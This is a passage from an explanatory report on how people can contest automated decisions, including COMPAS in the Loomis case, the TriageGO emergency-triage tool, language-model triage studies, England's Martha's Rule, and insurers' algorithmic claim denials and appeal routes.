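A split like that is a good reason to look at her case again, but not to reverse the refusal, since the same split would appear if the refusal were correct. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and ask only that people get enough information to start a review. That seems the right thing to require of an insurer, because the patient can hardly prove her whole case before anyone has agreed to examine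 it.

### Why a counterfactual explanation may not show a mistake

"With a higher income you would have been approved" is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Software typically produces one by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that gives a different outcome. A loan applicant can use the explanation to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse, but this approach assumes that the first refusal was correct.

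Any threshold puts some very similar people on opposite sides. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, a lender may be right to refuse a 17-year-old and accept an almost identical applicant of 18, because only the second is legally an adult. Even when two similar people should get the same decision, different decisions show only that one is wrong, and the mistake could be the other person's approval. The researchers reach similar conclusions about two other popular methods, LIME, which estimates how each factor pushed the result, and Anchors, which looks for a set of factors sufficient to produce it. At best, both show that the model makes errors somewhere near this person's case.

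Suppose the insurer tells the hip patient that it would have paid if she could walk less than 20 metres. She can walk only five, so this would expose the error in her file. It would be useless as recourse, since she should not try to make her walking worse. Huang and Grote give a similar example of a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. An explanation helps her only if it happens to mention that ratio. If the insurer had instead told the hip patient that it would have paid for an 85-year-old, she would have learned nothing about the mistake. Showing her the file would let her find it whichever explanation the insurer chose.

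Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the organisation usually chooses which one to give. It has little reason to pick one that helps the person win. Huang and Grote do see a use for counterfactuals about characteristics that should not count, such as race. They argue that a job applicant has grounds to demand a review if changing only the applicant's race would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason for the refusal. But checking for this can take many tests, because a model may respond to two characteristics together but to neither alone. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 combinations.

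This leaves a gap in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The judges wanted people to be able to contest decisions, yet they accepted that counterfactual information might be a sufficient explanation. A company could give a customer that explanation and still leave her with no grounds for a challenge. Her separate right to see her data covers errors in her file, but not errors in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can support wider rights, including a right to try other inputs and to learn how much equally good models disagree. That reading is possible, but the judgment did not go that far.

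### Evidence the model never considered

The husband's dementia isn't recorded in the file, so a copy of the file won't reveal it. The family have to tell the insurer about it, and a reviewer there has to be allowed to take it into account. If the reviewer only checks the existing fields and runs the model again, the result will be the same 35 percent.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue for admitting such evidence from a principle that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also cite a mathematical result about two decision-makers, one who makes the best possible use of the model's inputs and another who makes the best possible use of those inputs plus an extra fact. The second should make no more mistakes on average than the first. Intuitively, this is because the second can always ignore the extra fact. If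 the decision threshold is not 50 percent, the guarantee applies to mistakes weighted by their seriousness rather than to a simple count.

Reviewers don't use evidence perfectly, and people who challenge a decision mostly send in evidence that helps them. A reviewer who accepted every letter at face value could do worse than the model. The insurer also has no statistics on patients whose husbands have dementia, so the family must explain why the dementia matters. That favours people with articulate relatives or a helpful doctor. Still, a reviewer can ask for proof and allow for one-sided evidence, whereas a model with no field for a fact can't take it into account. The case for admitting outside evidence is strongest when the model is inaccurate or its estimate is close to the threshold.

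Some people won't know which facts about themselves matter to a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. Vegan diets can be low in iron, and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which, as they describe it, patients tend to have too much iron. He can challenge the rating on that basis only if he understands the connection between diet, iron and fatigue. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the model and the field and can ask people the right questions.

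### What Eric Loomis could not see

Secrecy has also been an issue in American sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that calculates risk scores from a defendant's criminal file and an interview.

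COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

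Loomis could check the answers and criminal history that went into the tool, but not how it weighed them, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated that as a trade secret. To use the distinction from the hip patient's case, he could look for errors in the data but not in the model. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that being unable to check the weighting violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

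Loomis lost his challenge in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The trial judge had said that he used the score only to corroborate his other findings and would have given the same sentence without it, and the higher court accepted that the score had not determined the outcome. That is a weak basis for the ruling, because a judge who has already seen a score can't easily know what he would have done without it. It also makes a challenge very hard to win, since a defendant would have to show that a secret calculation changed the judge's mind after the judge had denied it.

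The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any presentence report that contains the scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
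- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular checks as populations change;
- its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* drew attention to concerns about race and the lack of testing in Wisconsin. The warnings may make judges more cautious, but they don't give the defendant the missing information. The court also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. One justice objected in a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, because the company knew more about the tool than anyone else in the case.

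### Does access to evidence change the result?

Stewart collected 168 disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, people who obtained at least partial evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Success included settlements of at least $50,000. Good explanations made no visible difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence they could check, and all four lost.

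These figures don't show that access helps people win. Lawyers turn down claims they can't prove, and people with strong claims may find it easier to obtain evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. A single researcher also classified all the cases. In borderline cases, people counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong argument could put a case in the group with access. The paper's tables also give different counts of the people without access who lost, ten in one and twelve in another.

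Stewart says Loomis lost because he lacked full access to COMPAS. The Wisconsin court gave a different reason, and even with full access, Loomis would still have had to contend with the judge's statement that the score made no difference to the sentence.

### A right to contest, and its costs

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that American proposals for regulating AI have focused on whole systems, and they propose adding an individual right to contest decisions. This right would be modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the government must hear people before it takes something important from them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court ruled for a New Yorker whose welfare payments the city had stopped without a full hearing.

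Checks on whole systems can't replace such a right. An audit may show that the insurer's model is 95 percent accurate, but that doesn't help the people whose cases it gets wrong, and the audit would almost certainly miss one patient's mistyped walking distance. The right can't replace system checks either, because one patient can't see a pattern across thousands of refusals. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* therefore proposes group rights to contest AI systems.

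Private companies already run dispute procedures on a large scale. Kaminski and Urban examine several, including the one American law requires for credit card billing errors. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Medical necessity is harder to judge than a billing error, but the example shows that a legislature can require a private company to investigate a dispute and respond to it.

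Stewart would go further and let people test the system themselves. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the model that made it, and could then try up to 50 altered inputs. If a change that shouldn't matter moved the result across the threshold, the organisation would have to justify the difference. Huang and Grote propose something similar, with a case worker to help choose the questions. The hip patient could enter 5 metres and see the answer change to 70 percent. She would not need to sue first, whereas the patients suing UnitedHealthcare needed a court order to obtain documents about its model. But she could not test the effect of her husband's dementia, because the model has no input for it.

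One objection to openness is that people who learn how a model works will tailor their answers to it. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are likely to be best at this, so openness could increase inequality. The risk seems smaller when a patient challenges a past decision, since she has to document how far she could walk on a particular day. Stewart points out that American housing testers, who pose as applicants to detect discrimination, have worked since 1968 despite similar worries. Organisations might also cheat by programming a system to behave well only when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. To counter this, Stewart proposes unannounced audits and a legal duty to keep records of tests.

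Keeping the model and its data secret is a more technical problem. With enough queries, a competitor could reconstruct the model, or an outsider could infer private facts about the people in its data. Limiting queries reduces both risks but also makes the patient less likely to find the error. The procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case avoids this trade-off by letting a court or regulator see what the patient can't, but she has to wait much longer.

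Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Insurers would have to train extra models, run testing systems, pay case workers and read what people submit. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all. That reply is less convincing if the alternative is an overworked employee who makes as many mistakes and gives no better reasons.

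Some of these proposals take much less work than others. To correct data errors, Huang and Grote propose asking people to confirm their details and running the application again if something is wrong. An insurer could do that before it refuses anyone, and reading a doctor's letter about a husband with dementia takes a few minutes. Comparing 100 models takes much more work and makes most sense for decisions that are both serious and close to the threshold.

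## Overriding a machine's triage decision

If the software has rated the urgency of the 58-year-old man with the aching jaw too low, someone in the building has to notice soon, and the triage nurse has the first chance. The patient can't compare a hundred models or wait for a court to consider a trade secret claim.

### From the front desk to the treatment area

Suppose his hospital has adopted TriageGO, as the three American emergency departments described earlier did. The nurse enters his details and vital signs, and the software calculates its three risk estimates.

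In an invented example, the estimates are 1 percent for death or intensive care, 0.1 percent for emergency surgery and 12 percent for admission. The first two are below the hospital's thresholds, so the admission estimate determines the triage level, and the software recommends level 4.

According to Levin and colleagues, the explanation beside the level comes from Shapley values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered the estimate. The man's explanation might mention his normal heart rate and oxygen level. Both are correct, but a person having a heart attack can have normal readings too. The explanation also covers only what the nurse typed in, which doesn't include the sweating she may have noticed, or what she may have heard about the ache starting on the stairs and his brother dying of a heart attack at 50.

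If she changes the 4 to a 2, staff see him at once and can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. If she accepts the 4, he goes to the area for minor complaints. The recommendation uses information from his arrival, so it won't reflect any change in his condition until somebody takes new readings. Taking them requires staff time, which is scarcest when the department is crowded and patients wait longest.

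### Why agreeing with the tool is not the same as being right

Taylor and colleagues published the original study of TriageGO in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared 83,404 visits in the 180 days before each of the three departments adopted the tool with 91,244 visits in the 180 days after. They also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. This second comparison can't show that overriding the tool harms patients, however large the difference between the nurses.

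Nobody assigned nurses at random to agree or disagree with the triage tool. A nurse who mostly sees ambulance arrivals at night will see confusing cases more often than a colleague on a weekday morning. She will probably override the tool more often, and her patients will do worse for reasons unrelated to her overrides.

Researchers who judge nurses by how well their triage levels predict admission or intensive care also give an advantage to nurses who copy the tool, because its developers trained it to predict those outcomes. A successful override can even look like a mistake. If a nurse raises a patient's level and early treatment keeps him out of intensive care, the records show an urgent rating for a patient who never went there.

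The rate at which nurses agree with a triage tool doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose the tool is right about 95 of every 100 patients. One nurse accepts every recommendation and gets 95 right. Another overrides 15, correcting four of the tool's five errors but changing 11 correct levels, and gets 88 right. If the four were heart attacks and the 11 were people with minor complaints whom she moved up one level, most patients would prefer the second nurse. To find out whether overrides help, researchers would need to follow the overridden cases, separating patients whom nurses moved up from those they moved down. A trial that hid the tool's recommendation from nurses for a random half of patients would be better.

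The developers have a financial interest in the tool's success. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who helped develop TriageGO at Johns Hopkins University and worked on the 2025 study, are now affiliated with Danaher, the diagnostics company that owns the tool. Taylor and seven others wrote the later economic analysis of the same departments. Three of the eight list Danaher as an employer, and a fourth works for Radiometer, a Danaher subsidiary.

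Hospitals have a financial interest too. Levin and colleagues estimated in that economic analysis that the departments' operating margin rose from 5.8 to 13.4 percent after they adopted the tool, mainly because they handled 9.6 percent more visits without more staff or space. The starting margin came from national figures rather than the hospitals' accounts. They also calculated that a crowded department whose efficiency rose by 5 percent could pay up to $66.02 a visit for such a tool and still break even. The limit was only $4.69 when they assumed that every extra visit costs as much as the average one. If the higher figure is roughly right, a hospital earns more when patients move through quickly, and its managers have a reason to prefer nurses who accept a level 4.

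### When no clinician is there at first

Now suppose the man stays at home and opens a symptom checker on his phone. It takes him through a fixed series of branching questions, including where the pain is, how long it has lasted and whether he is short of breath, and then makes a recommendation. If it recommends painkillers and a dentist, no nurse sees that advice. Only the man can override it, and he opened the app because he didn't know how serious the ache was.

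People who phone England's NHS 111 line usually speak first to a health adviser who is not a clinician. The adviser works through questions from a computer program and can pass the call to a nurse or paramedic. The adviser can hear that a caller is struggling to breathe, but lacks a nurse's training to judge whether the program's recommendation is right. Clinicians also check many calls for which the program recommends a lower-priority ambulance or a trip to the emergency department. These checks are mostly meant to catch over-triage, so they do little for a caller whom the program wrongly sends to a pharmacist.

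Online requests to general practices in England rose from 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. Not all of these requests go through an automated triage tool, but the systems that handle them increasingly use AI to direct patients before a clinician is involved. The researchers searched four databases for studies of such tools with real patients in primary care. They screened more than 1,400 records and found four that qualified.

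| Where, and what patients used | What counted as the correct answer | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, a website | A nurse's assessment | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canada, a tablet in the waiting room | A physician's assessment | 2% | 27% of the emergency patients |
| United States, a COVID-19 tool in a patient portal | Whether the patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours | 2 of 16 patients | Not reported |
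| Netherlands, a phone app | A telephone nurse's advice | 11% | 8% |

Under-triage ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent and over-triage from 8 to 29 percent, but much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The Canadian researchers counted under-triage only if the tool missed an urgent problem that could have led to harm, while the Finnish researchers counted every rating below the nurse's. The Finnish researchers still classed 97.6 percent of the results as safe, because they considered a lower rating unsafe only if the tool gave non-urgent or self-care advice to someone the nurse considered urgent. Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies and estimated that 90.8 percent of ratings were safe, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 31.9 to 99.5 percent. They call the estimate exploratory, and the interval is so wide that the tool could be very good or dangerous.

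The evidence on harm is weaker still. None of the four studies reported a serious adverse event, but the review's outcomes table lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all of them. The Finnish team examined 21 critical cases individually and found none in which the tool had compromised a patient's safety. The Dutch team found that none of its 14 under-triaged cases involved life-threatening symptoms. But no study followed patients over time. If the man took the painkillers and had a heart attack the next day, a study like these could have recorded a disagreement with a nurse but missed the heart attack.

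Patients' own decisions make the American results harder to interpret. Of the people whom the COVID-19 tool rated as emergencies, 53 percent did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. The study's measure can't show whether they were right to stay at home or ignored good advice. In the Dutch study, 60 percent of the people whom the app rated too urgent intended to follow its advice, so over-triage at home probably adds to the load on clinics.

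None of the four studies checked whether its tool made more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. All four tools ran on rules or decision trees that people had written, so these figures don't apply to patients who describe their symptoms to a language model.

### What researchers count as the correct level

Several studies have compared nurses or physicians with language models on real emergency patients. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of 1,505 children in Istanbul, the correct triage level was the one an experienced paediatric specialist chose 15 to 30 minutes after the child arrived. The specialists had more time than the nurses and could examine the child, which makes their answer a reasonable standard. But the researchers didn't check whether two specialists would have given the same child the same level.

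The nurses were slightly more accurate overall than Grok 3, but they recognised only 48 of the 129 children the specialists considered critically ill. ChatGPT 4o recognised 107 and Grok 3 recognised 126. Grok 3 did so by rating 36.3 percent of all the children as more urgent than they were, and nearly two-thirds of the children it rated as critical were not critically ill. The nurses more often underestimated urgency, under-triaging 34.5 percent of the children and over-triaging 12.4 percent. They recognised 59.5 percent of the critically ill children who had a chronic illness but only 28.3 percent of the others, perhaps because a known illness made them more cautious.

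Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used two standards to assess 236 past cases from a Hong Kong hospital. Two senior nurses rated each case without seeing its original triage level, and a third settled disagreements. For 226 of the cases, the researchers also looked at how ill the patient turned out to be.

The researchers tested the language model DeepSeek-V3 alone and with access to Hong Kong's triage guidelines and 3,000 other cases from the hospital. The model agreed with the senior nurses in 54.2 percent of cases alone and 80.2 percent with the reference material. Of the 130 patients who became seriously ill, the version with reference material identified 124, while the nurses who originally triaged them had identified 117. The difference is only seven patients at one hospital, and the model read old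 notes rather than influencing anyone's care. As in the TriageGO comparison, outcomes are also an imperfect standard because prompt treatment can make an urgent rating look unnecessary afterwards.

A third study, *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), found that ChatGPT agreed with emergency physicians on about 86 percent of 138 patients in Riyadh. A senior consultant then rated only the disputed cases and agreed with ChatGPT in 43 percent of them. This figure can easily mislead because the consultant never saw the cases on which ChatGPT and the physicians agreed, so it does not measure ChatGPT's accuracy across all patients. The tables also list 13 matches for the physicians and 9 for ChatGPT among 21 disputed cases. That is impossible if the two disagreed every time, since the consultant could match only one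 of them in each case.

### Raising a level and lowering one

Alomari and colleagues consider over-triage generally safer than under-triage. In the man's case, a wrong level 4 could kill him if he is having a heart attack, while a wrong level 2 for a tooth abscess would use an ECG, some staff time and perhaps a bed that somebody else needed.

A simple calculation shows how much this should affect the nurse. Let *p* be the probability that he is seriously ill, *U* the harm from rating a seriously ill patient too low, and *O* the harm from rating anyone else too high. Raising his level does less harm on average if

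*p* × *U* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, or equivalently *p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*).

If under-triage is 50 times as harmful as over-triage, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, so she should raise his level on a fairly slight suspicion that he is seriously ill. If the software had recommended level 2, she should be about 98 percent sure that he wasn't seriously ill before lowering it.

However, *O* grows as more people move up. Wong and Wong report that Hong Kong's public emergency departments aim to treat category 3 patients within 30 minutes and category 4 patients within 120. If nurses moved everyone in category 4 up to category 3, they would soon be unable to meet the 30-minute target. In a full department, unnecessarily assigning one patient to level 2 can delay treatment for another who is having a heart attack.

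A hospital's rules can treat over-triage and under-triage differently. They might let any nurse raise a patient's triage level alone, but require a written reason or a second clinician to lower it. The departments that used TriageGO let nurses raise or lower the recommended level freely.

A stricter rule would always apply the more urgent of the nurse's level and the software's. In Hong Kong, the model with reference material missed six of the 130 seriously ill patients, so this rule would have missed at most six, and fewer if the nurses had caught any of those. But it would also have kept every over-triage by the nurse or the software. With Grok 3 in Istanbul, at least 547 of the 1,505 children would have been given too urgent a level. If lowering a level required a second signature from a senior clinician, that clinician would have to review about 36 of every 100 children and would probably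 start signing without looking. The rule therefore depends on software that doesn't over-triage much.

Neither version of the override rule would help the man if the nurse accepted the software's level 4. Automation bias makes the nurse more likely to accept it. Protecting him therefore requires a separate instruction, for example that every adult above a certain age with chest, arm or jaw pain gets an ECG whatever the software recommends.

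Rules that make it easier to raise a patient's triage level than to lower it still seem worth having if they add little work. A nurse should be able to raise any patient's level without explaining why. Lowering a patient from level 1 or 2 justifies a second opinion, because a mistake there can be fatal. For a move from level 3 to 4, a short recorded reason is probably enough. Staff should also be free to lower a level when they learn something new, such as a normal test result, or levels will only go up. These recommendations are based on the consequences of each error, and neither the Istanbul study nor the Hong Kong study tested such a rule. A hospital that adopts one should check what happens to patients whose levels nurses change.

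### How a patient or relative can object

The man can question the triage decision without knowing that software was involved. He can tell the nurse that the ache has spread or that he feels faint, and ask her to take his readings again. He can also ask what she entered about him, in case his high blood pressure or his pain on the stairs is missing from the record. If he is still worried, he or his wife can ask for the nurse in charge or a senior doctor.

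US federal law requires emergency departments at Medicare-participating hospitals to give a medical screening examination to anyone who asks for care. Triage alone doesn't satisfy that duty, so a hospital can't lawfully send a patient away unexamined because of a level 4 triage rating. The law doesn't set a maximum wait, however. A patient using a symptom checker at home can ignore its advice and call an ambulance.

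England has a more formal route called Martha's Rule. If patients, relatives or staff believe a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding, they can call a dedicated hospital number to request a rapid review by a different team. The government and the National Health Service committed to it after Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021. Her family had repeatedly raised concerns, and a coroner found she would probably have survived if she had reached intensive care sooner.

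The reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician independent of the team treating the patient, and should make sure the caller hears the outcome. *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, advises callers to explain what has changed, when it began, whom they have already told and why they are still worried. They don't have to diagnose the problem. Martha’s Rule doesn't entitle them to a particular test or treatment, or give them a general right to a second opinion.

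Hospitals recorded 19,177 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). The July 2026 total of 1,678 was the highest for any month. Families and carers made 72 percent of the calls, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's breakdown of the same figures. Of all the calls, 5,660 concerned acute deterioration, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care, and 2,683 led to another change in treatment. Some of those patients would have received the same care without a call, but the counts can't show how many. NHS England publishes the counts as management information and, in *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026), advises against comparing them with earlier reports.

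Hospital staff use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to spot patients who are deteriorating. In the year to May 2026, 82 percent of the calls relatives and staff made about deterioration concerned patients whose score would not have triggered a response, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*. The score doesn't necessarily miss 82 percent of deteriorating patients, because when it does trigger, staff are more likely to respond and relatives have less reason to call. But 69 percent of the calls about patients the score would have missed led to a transfer or another change in treatment, so relatives and staff were often noticing real problems that the measurements didn't show. A triage tool that relies heavily on vital signs could have the same weakness.

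Martha's Rule does not yet cover most emergency waiting rooms. On 22 September 2026 NHS England announced that it would extend the rule to every hospital emergency department by March 2028, including waiting rooms, reception areas and corridors where patients wait for a bed. Penningtons Manches Cooper points out that the extension doesn't automatically cover urgent treatment centres or minor injury units on separate sites. If an app or telephone service sends a patient to one of these, the patient may have no Martha's Rule number to call.

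Seven NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, tested the rule in their emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026. They received 69 calls, or between one and two per trust each month. Some calls led to urgent surgery or intensive care, and the trusts didn't need extra clinical staff. The low number suggests that worried families are unlikely to overwhelm the reviewers, but it could also mean that few people in those waiting rooms knew they could call.

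Awareness of Martha's Rule is uneven. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32 percent had heard of it, and those with a higher education were four times as likely to know about it, according to EIN Presswire's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*. An evaluation at three hospitals found that the scheme was harder to use for people who were alone, older, cognitively impaired or had difficulty with the language. Patients from the most deprived group still accounted for 26.1 percent of the deterioration calls, compared with 14.5 percent for the least deprived. The difference may partly reflect how often each group is seriously ill in hospital.

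The rule is also meant for patients who get worse, rather than those given the wrong triage level at the start. If the man's ache hasn't changed since he arrived, he isn't obviously getting worse, even if the software and the nurse were wrong from the beginning. He would do better to tell the staff he is worried about his heart and ask whether he should have an ECG now.

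## Physician review and appeals of insurance denials

Unlike the man in the waiting room, the 74-year-old woman with the broken hip has a formal right of appeal. Suppose she has a Medicare Advantage plan and is recovering in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Private insurers run the Medicare Advantage version, which covered 33 million people in 2024. Its rules require a physician or another qualified health professional to review any denial made on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

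### How a refusal reaches a physician

An insurer's software usually checks a request before any person does. It confirms that the patient is covered and compares the diagnosis and other details with the insurer's criteria. If these meet the criteria, the software can approve the request at once. Insurers have long used decision trees for this, and some now add models trained on past claims, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a nonprofit that researches health policy.

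A request that the software doesn't approve typically goes to a nurse, who checks the patient's records against the criteria. The nurse can approve the request but must refer a likely denial to a physician, whom insurers call a medical director. The physician can approve the request, deny it or ask the patient's doctor for more information.

The software can influence a refusal on this route, though it doesn't issue one. It determines which files the physician sees, and it may supply the summary or the estimate at the top of each one. For a patient already in a nursing facility, that estimate can be the number of days she will need care. A tool called nH Predict makes this prediction by comparing her with a database of about six million other patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical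 of insurers. If the prediction for the hip patient is 12 days, a physician who opens her file on day 12 starts with a number that suggests she should be going home.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A physician's signature on an insurance denial doesn't guarantee that the physician reviewed the claim. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The system checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one that Cigna accepted as a reason for the billed test or treatment. If it wasn't, the system prepared a denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The investigation found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000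 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours to sign. A physician working 40 hours a week has about 350 hours in two months, so one physician could sign them all in less than a third of that time. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, and Cigna would have needed about 143 full-time physicians.

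The ten-minute review time is an assumption, and is probably too long for a cheap blood test billed under the wrong code. At one minute each, the reviews would still have required 14 physicians. Cigna could also have avoided much of this work by paying small claims automatically, or by asking the doctor's office for the missing diagnosis before denying the claim.

Cigna responded that PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it speeds up payments to doctors. The company also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anybody care. A patient whose insurer refuses a bill may still have to pay it, however. If PxDx isn't AI, a state law that restricts only AI might not cover it.

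Cigna's members are still in court over the system. On 30 October, they asked a federal court in California to let them sue as a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In a separate case, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need. According to KFF, the allegations didn't necessarily involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement that set up a compensation fund.

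### What the physician must consider

Medicare Advantage regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 prohibit insurers from deciding medical necessity with software that doesn't take the patient's own circumstances into account. The guidance comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. Under it, for example, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but can't stop paying based on the prediction alone.

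The guidance requires the decision to take account of her medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Software that uses her age, her diagnosis and how far she can walk doesn't meet that requirement, though the insurer could argue that it considers her circumstances. Almost any statistical model would meet that looser standard. A physician who reads the notes could see that the therapist measured 5 metres, not 50. The notes may also mention her husband's dementia, if a nurse wrote it down.

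Several states have passed their own laws on who may refuse a request on medical grounds.

| State law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed clinician who is competent in the relevant field decides; software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director reviews each refusal individually and doesn't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
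| Texas, SB 815 | An automated system may not make a refusal, even in part |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care, and must use the patient's own clinical history |

A similar law in Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to issue a denial and bars denials based solely on an automated process.

The differences in wording could decide a case. Suppose a physician sees a short summary of the hip patient's file and the estimate of 35 percent, and signs the refusal after ten seconds. If the law only bars software from being the sole basis for a refusal, the insurer can cite the summary, the nurse's note and the signature as other bases. If the law requires the physician to personally review the refusal, as Arizona's does, ten seconds on a summary is much harder to defend. In Texas, the insurer would have to argue that the estimate played no part in the refusal, even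 though the physician saw it.

A personal review requirement also applies to a system like PxDx, whether or not it is called AI. But none of these laws sets a minimum time per case, so regulators have to look at how the reviews are done, as those who enforce the GDPR do. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated system at any time, and California requires insurers to review their tools' accuracy periodically. Utah instead requires insurers to tell patients and doctors that they use AI.

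The hip patient can't rely on any of these state laws, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Most Americans with insurance through an employer can't rely on them either, because their employers pay claims out of their own funds and the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act exempts such plans from most state insurance rules. KFF also notes that the state laws mostly concern medical necessity. An insurer may not need a clinician to refuse a treatment that the policy excludes.

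### The federal threat to state laws

KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. Congress or the courts could override these laws. Congressional Republicans tried and failed in 2025 to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, citing "excessive State regulation" (quoted in PYMNTS). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. His administration has since asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome.

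An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, as the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues, although the organisation accepts that the threat of a federal lawsuit puts real pressure on states. Congress could override the state laws, but as of May it had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The administration's proposal would preserve general state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers, so the outcome may depend on how each state wrote its rule. Laws that name AI or algorithms are easier to challenge than Arizona's requirement, which would be difficult to attack as an AI law because it applies whether or not the recommendation came from AI.

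Politics may protect state limits on insurers' use of AI, at least for a while. States led by both parties have adopted such limits, and in a December Fox News poll cited by KFF Health News, 63 percent of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI.

### The steps of a Medicare Advantage appeal

When a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses a request, the first appeal, called a reconsideration, goes back to the insurer. If the dispute is about medical necessity, a physician with suitable expertise who had no part in the first decision must make the new one. At this stage, a family can submit a therapist's note or a doctor's letter.

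If the insurer upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an independent review entity, a company that works for Medicare, not the insurer. The patient doesn't have to ask. Private plans from the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces and Medicaid managed care, where private insurers cover people on low incomes, have no such automatic step, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

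A patient who loses again can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge if enough money is in dispute. After that, the patient can appeal to the Medicare Appeals Council and then to a federal court, where the amount in dispute must be larger. Few patients who are waiting for treatment can use these appeals in time, so they often serve people who have already paid for the care and want the money back.

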